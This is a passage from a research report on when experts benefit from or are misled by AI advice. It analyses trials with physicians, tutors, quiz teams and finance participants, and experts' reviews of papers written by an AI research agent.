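This is positive only if p is less than the break-even accuracy, (U − W) ÷ (R − W). General scepticism therefore makes people more accurate only when they would do better without the AI, and makes them less accurate when the AI is worth using.

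To help people use a good AI, training has to make them reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones. Some lessons about AI could do this. For example, a physician who learns that language models tend to overlook details that don't fit the most common diagnosis might look for such details in each case. But recognising that a blood pressure reading doesn't fit a diagnosis takes medical knowledge, which a course on AI doesn't teach.

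To measure the training's effect, researchers would have to assign the course at random and give all participants both right and wrong advice. They could then see whether the course made people better at distinguishing the two or just more sceptical of all advice.

### What the trials can show about experience

The 2025 trial was open to physicians with provisional or full registration, so it could have included both recent graduates and doctors with long careers. Its main results are averages for each group of 22 and aren't broken down by years of practice. With groups this small, such a breakdown would be very imprecise.

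The planned sample of 50 was large enough to detect a difference of 8 points between the two groups, according to the AEA RCT Registry. Detecting whether experience changes that difference is much harder because, as at BCG, the researchers would have to compare the effect in two smaller groups. If each group is half the sample, the margin of error is twice as large as for the main result.

In the 2025 trial, the margin of error on the difference between the less and more experienced halves of the physicians was about 11 points. If the errors had lowered the less experienced half's scores by 19 points and the more experienced half's by 9, the average drop would still be 14 points and the difference between the halves would not be statistically significant. A trial would need about 240 physicians to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 7 points, half the average effect. Only 22 of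 the 44 physicians saw planted errors, in three cases each, so all the evidence on how individuals handled flawed advice comes from 66 diagnoses.

The secondary questions planned for the follow-up trial included whether physicians' experience, gender, or previous use of language models changed how much the warning helped. The preprint's summary reports only the overall gain of 7.6 points, not whether it varied with experience. Even with 72 physicians, a comparison between two halves would have a margin of error of about 12 points. If the warning had helped only one half, the difference would have been about 15 points, and the trial would probably have detected it only a little more than half the time.

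Even a clear result on whether experienced physicians benefit more from the warning would not show whether experience protects them from AI errors. They might benefit less because they already catch the errors without it, or because they ignore both the warning and the advice. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to compare the experienced and inexperienced physicians who saw no warning, and know how each group would have done without AI.

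*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* reports a trial in Japan in which 22 physicians at three levels of training diagnosed 16 patients from written vignettes. For each patient, half the physicians also saw an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, which left out the correct one for eight of the patients. This design can help test whether expertise protects against AI errors because it included unaided diagnoses of the same cases, right and wrong advice, and physicians with a range of experience. But there were only five interns, eight residents and nine attending physicians, divided between two groups, so one unusually good or bad intern could change the result for that level.

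DHInsights reports on a study in which doctors seemed no better than people with no medical training at identifying errors in an AI's classification of patients. Viñas, one of the researchers, partly blames causal illusion, the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated. If many patients get better after a doctor gives them a treatment the AI recommended, the doctor may credit the AI and the treatment even if the patients would have recovered anyway.

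The study suggests that the effect may be weaker in specialties where doctors constantly adjust treatment, because they have more chances to see that a classification is wrong. The researchers are more worried about general practice, which relies heavily on sorting patients into broad categories. On that view, how often doctors discover mistakes may matter as much as their medical knowledge.

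## Experts outside medicine: errors caught and correct answers refused

Experts who distrust an AI avoid some of its mistakes but also refuse some of its correct answers. In the COPD experiment, the experienced radiologists gained nothing from correct advice, partly because they often ignored it. Studies of tutors, quiz players and people making financial decisions give a clearer idea of what people lose by refusing correct answers and why they refuse them.

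### Tutors who overruled a mostly correct AI

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website for paid study participants, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student well. Good praise links a student's success to effort, so "good job" alone doesn't count. Everyone first studied a short training module on praise. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the right answers.

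Each participant judged 20 pieces of praise without AI and 80 with GPT-4's verdict. The verdict appeared alone, with a written explanation, with highlighted words, or with both. GPT-4 was right on 88% of the full set, but the researchers chose tasks on which it was right 80% of the time. They also made its first five suggestions correct so that participants wouldn't lose confidence in it early.

The figures with AI in the table are averages over the four types of display.

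| | Tutors | Online novices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Wrong on tasks the AI got wrong, without its advice | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Wrong on tasks the AI got wrong, with its advice | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Wrong on tasks the AI got right, without its advice | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Wrong on tasks the AI got right, with its advice | 18.1% | 10.8% |

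Chen and colleagues count every wrong answer on a task the AI got wrong as over-reliance, which gives rates of about 70% for tutors and 80% for novices. But both groups got more than half of these tasks wrong without any advice, so the wrong advice lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points for tutors and 26 for novices.

Under-reliance was higher among tutors, who answered wrongly on 18% of the tasks the AI got right, compared with 11% for novices. Right advice raised the tutors' accuracy on these tasks by 7 points and the novices' by 11.5. Because right advice was four times as common as wrong advice, the novices' larger gains outweighed their larger losses. Per 100 tasks, novices gained about 9 correct answers from right advice and lost about 5 to wrong advice, while tutors gained about 6 and lost about 4.

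The novices' lead is less certain than this suggests. With AI, they scored about 4 points higher than the tutors, but they were already 2 points ahead without it, and that 2-point gap could easily be chance. The test of whether AI helped novices more than tutors was not significant either (p = 0.34).

The tutors' unaided accuracy also makes it hard to call them experts on this task. They were 22 years old on average, and the training module may have taught the novices most of what the task required. The study is therefore better evidence about people who have reason to think of themselves as experts than about people who know more.

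### Why the novices' trust paid off

On 20 tasks, a tutor working alone would have disagreed with the AI about six times. The AI would have been right in about four of those cases and the tutor in two. A tutor who couldn't tell these cases apart would do better by always accepting the AI's answer.

Comparing answers with and without AI gives an estimate of how often people accepted the AI's answer when they would otherwise have disagreed with it. Assuming the AI never pushed anyone away from its own answer, tutors accepted it in about 28% of disagreements where the AI was right and 37% of those where it was wrong. Novices accepted it in about 52% and 56%. Neither group accepted the AI's answer more often when it was right, so the tutors seem to have been more stubborn than the novices but no better at telling when the AI was right.

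The break-even formula shows how often the AI had to be right to help each group:

- Tutors: 18.0 ÷ (18.0 + 7.0) = 72%
- Novices: 26.0 ÷ (26.0 + 11.5) = 69%

The AI was right 80% of the time, so it helped both groups. If it had been right less than 69% of the time, both would have done better without it.

The novices would still have outscored the tutors with a somewhat worse AI. They were about 10 points less accurate than the tutors when the AI was wrong and 7 points more accurate when it was right, so the tutors would have scored higher only if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time (10.0 ÷ (10.0 + 7.3)). These thresholds assume that people would trust a worse AI as much as they trusted this one. In practice, participants who saw more mistakes would probably have become more cautious.

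Written explanations also made people trust the AI more. They raised the error rate by about 6 percentage points on tasks the AI got wrong and lowered it by about 3 on tasks it got right, with no significant change in overall accuracy. Participants who saw an explanation or highlights took 10 to 13 seconds per task, compared with 6 or 7 with the verdict alone, but were no better at spotting errors.

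### Quiz players with AI teammates

Quiz players made much better use of AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments of quizbowl, an academic quiz for teams. The 23 players, who had competed for 3.2 years on average, formed nine teams. For each game, a team chose two AI teammates from a pool of systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

On the "bonus" questions, the players first agreed on an answer without AI. They then saw each AI's answer, with its confidence and an explanation, before giving the final answer that was scored. One question asked for the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players said nitrogen. One AI made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The players correctly kept nitrogen.

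The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. An AI teammate picked at random would have been right 59.4% of the time. Even a player who always knew which of the two AIs to trust would have scored only 77.6% by copying.

Gor and colleagues measured two kinds of mistake:

- **Missed help:** The team's first answer was wrong, the right answer appeared somewhere in an AI's output, and the team kept its own answer. This happened in 3.9% of 998 opportunities, or 39 times.
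- **Being misled:** The team's first answer was right, at least one AI was wrong, and the team switched to a wrong answer. This happened in 1.7% of 666 opportunities, or 11 times.

These rates probably make the players look better than they were, because the researchers seem to have counted cases that don't fit their definitions. The two AIs agreed in 421 of the 666 cases, but both failed to support the team's right answer in only 62. So in at least 359 cases, both AIs were right and the team received no wrong advice. The 998 and 666 opportunities also add up to more than the 1,440 bonus answers in the dataset, although no answer can belong to both groups.

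The 62 cases where neither AI supported the team's correct answer are a better test of resistance. Teams gave up that answer in eight of them (12.9%). Gor and colleagues also report that teams adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time, which implies that they missed 5.6% of opportunities to do so.

Confident teams accounted for about 30 of the 39 cases of missed help. They missed 16.9% of their opportunities, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams. About half of all the misses came from 31 cases in which one AI supported the team's wrong answer while the other had the right one. Teams kept the wrong answer in 64.5% of those cases.

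### Resisting wrong advice and using right advice

The quiz players resisted most wrong advice and still used most of the right advice. The other groups mostly did one at the expense of the other. The table compares them with the dermatologists and art participants whose data Liu reanalysed.

| | Wrong answers corrected after right advice | Right answers given up after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
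| Dermatologists judging skin lesions | 10% | 14% |
| Tutors judging praise | 28% | 37% |
| Lay people judging art | 31% | 33% |
| Online novices judging praise | 52% | 56% |
| Quiz teams | 94% | 13% |

In the first four rows, groups that corrected more wrong answers generally gave up more right ones too, although the art participants did slightly better than the tutors on both measures. None of these four groups corrected wrong answers more often than it gave up right ones. They differ mostly in how much they trust the AI, and whether more trust helps depends on how often the AI is right. Only the quiz teams did much better on one measure without doing worse on the other, which is what people usually expect from expertise.

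The comparison is rough because the tutoring figures are estimates from separate sets of tasks, the quiz players worked in teams, and the quiz figure for right answers given up comes from only 62 cases. The quiz tournaments also had no novices, so it's unclear how much of the result comes from the players' knowledge and how much from the game.

The players' knowledge did seem to help when the two AIs disagreed with each other or with the team. In 307 such cases, the team or at least one AI had the right answer, and an observer noted how the players chose. When they relied on their own knowledge, they were right 90.9% of the time. In the about 11 cases where they went by the AIs' confidence scores, they were right 54.5% of the time. Teams probably relied on their own knowledge when they had some, so part of the difference may come from those questions being easier for them.

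The game was a favourable setting for experts, partly because it is easier to recognise the right answer to a factual question than to recall it. A player who has forgotten a composer's name may see at once that an AI's suggestion fits the clues, whereas a physician can't confirm a diagnosis that way. Players also weren't confident in their first answer in most of the cases counted as missed-help opportunities, so accepting a suggestion didn't mean giving up a firm belief.

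The players also got quick feedback, which consultants and physicians rarely get. On "tossup" questions, which any player or AI could interrupt to answer, everyone learned within moments whether an answer was right. The players used this to judge their AI teammates. When the two AIs disagreed on a bonus question, the rate at which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds.

Quiz players are also used to judging how sure they are, because a wrong interruption loses points. Their interruptions were wrong 20% of the time, compared with 29.4% for the AIs.

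Even in this setting, Gor and colleagues found that a team's skill at answering questions did not predict how well it used AI. One of the strongest teams rejected too much correct advice, one of the weakest accepted too much wrong advice, and teams in the middle struck the best balance. With only nine teams, this pattern could be due to chance, but it fits the finding that confident teams missed the most help.

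Teams also had to decide whether to trust an AI before seeing its answer. They could mute an AI teammate, which stopped it from interrupting tossup questions for the rest of the game. One team did this after an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, when the right answer was Christ. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. The exception was a strong team that muted its AIs too readily. Teams muted later than the ideal moment in 73% of cases and too early in 18%. The early decisions came about ten questions too soon on average, so those teams lost the AI's help for half a game.

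### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI that declined to answer when it was unsure would make fewer mistakes in the answers it gave. By the formula for warning signals, this could help experts more than novices, because a user who gets no advice must rely on their own knowledge. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and declines to answer 60% of the questions it would get wrong and 10% of those it would get right. The invented expert from the start of this report would score 1.2 points higher than with an AI that always answers, and the invented novice would score 0.8 points lower.

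That calculation assumes that people treat the remaining advice as they did before. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this assumption. Participants made eight personal-finance decisions, and one group saw "No advice available" on two of the first six. The researchers had told this group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to be beneficial, but they actually chose the two decisions at random so they could study how people react to missing advice separately from any improvement in the advice. The other group received advice on all eight decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the table shows how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

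| | Advice on every decision | Advice withheld on two decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Withholding advice had significantly different effects on the two groups (p = 0.016). The increase among self-rated experts seems to come from preventing a decline. Among self-rated experts who always received advice, acceptance of advice on questions they had first got wrong fell from 57% early in the experiment to 41% later. Among those who had some advice withheld, it rose from 61% to 67%. These figures come from only 182 answers.

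Wolczynski and colleagues think weighing constant advice tires people who already have a view. Self-rated experts who had some advice withheld rated their mental effort at 2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 for those who always received it. But the researchers estimate that this lower effort accounted for only about 2 points of the increase in acceptance, so most of the increase remains unexplained.

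All the advice in the experiment was sound, so accepting more of it could not make anyone's answers worse. If the AI had sometimes been wrong, the self-rated experts would also have accepted more of its mistakes. Withholding advice makes them less resistant to the AI, which helps only if the AI is right often enough.

The difference between the two groups' reactions depended on self-ratings, not measured accuracy, so the researchers conclude that perceived rather than actual competence matters here. However, a handful of questions is a crude test of financial knowledge, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of actual competence.

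People who feel competent have a reason to refuse advice, whether or not they are competent. Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the novices, but they still overruled the AI more often. In professionals, confidence and knowledge usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one led to a refusal. Knowledge can help someone pick out the wrong suggestions, while confidence leads them to reject right and wrong ones alike. The quiz teams had plenty of knowledge, but they missed far more help when they felt sure.

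### Researchers reviewing AI work on their own questions

In all these experiments, people had only seconds or minutes to judge an AI's answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave experts a much better chance to find mistakes. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 in credits to produce a paper. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if for the conference.

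Each reviewer rejected a different paper by the agent. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute scored one 2 out of 6 ("Reject"), and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto scored the other 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject").

Africa's paper was about whether researchers can control a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, as separate traits by changing the model's weights. Nguyen's was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and the agent had to design an alarm for when such a model became less accurate on new data. The table lists some of the faults the reviewers found, with a judgement of what it probably took to recognise each one.

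| Fault in the agent's paper | What recognising it probably took |
|---|---|
| Tried a few signals inside the model, then concluded that no such signal could work | General scientific reasoning |
| Measured a trait by counting words typical of it, after training the model on text full of such words | General knowledge of measurement |
| Chose five traits by hand, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", instead of using an established set | Knowledge of personality research |
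| Used small, hand-written training data, which probably explains why the model showed no harmful behaviour | Experience with experiments that try to produce such behaviour |
| Presented an alarm that was either identical to one earlier method or part of another | Knowledge of two particular papers |
| Wrote its own version of a rival method instead of using the public code | Knowledge of the rival method |

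Specialised knowledge also helped the reviewers see what was right. Nguyen knew from his own work that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so he accepted that part of the result but rejected the agent's conclusion. One experiment found that a model trained to write in a misaligned style did not go on to misbehave more broadly. Africa recognised that researchers would have expected the opposite, and that no public paper had reported this finding.

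AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents could ask another copy of the model to review their drafts, and its final reviews criticised the hand-picked traits, the word-counting measure and the home-made version of the rival method. Kirgis and colleagues think the human experts differed mainly in knowing which faults mattered most. The AI reviews listed serious problems alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The copy usually gave a "Weak Reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright, and a separate AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. That tool could have misled a researcher without the experts' background.

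The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and Kirgis and colleagues note that reviewing work this closely takes days. The reviewers also knew an AI had written the papers and had been asked to look for faults. A researcher who asks an AI agent to summarise papers before a meeting has none of these advantages.

Both papers were poor, so a reviewer who rejected all AI-written work would have reached the same verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about the AI reviewers, but it also applies to the human ones. Experts would have to review good AI research to show whether they refuse that too. An author might do so because they prefer their own approach. Africa said in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", although he still rated its originality 3 out of 4.

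Two papers with one reviewer each can't show how often researchers adopt an AI's mistakes in everyday work, and nobody outside the field reviewed the papers for comparison. The research team also disclosed that some core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which could have influenced the design or interpretation. A study of everyday use would give researchers ordinary tasks, such as checking an analysis or summarising papers, with AI output that is sometimes wrong. It would also need to compare them with a group working without AI and with researchers from other fields doing the same tasks.
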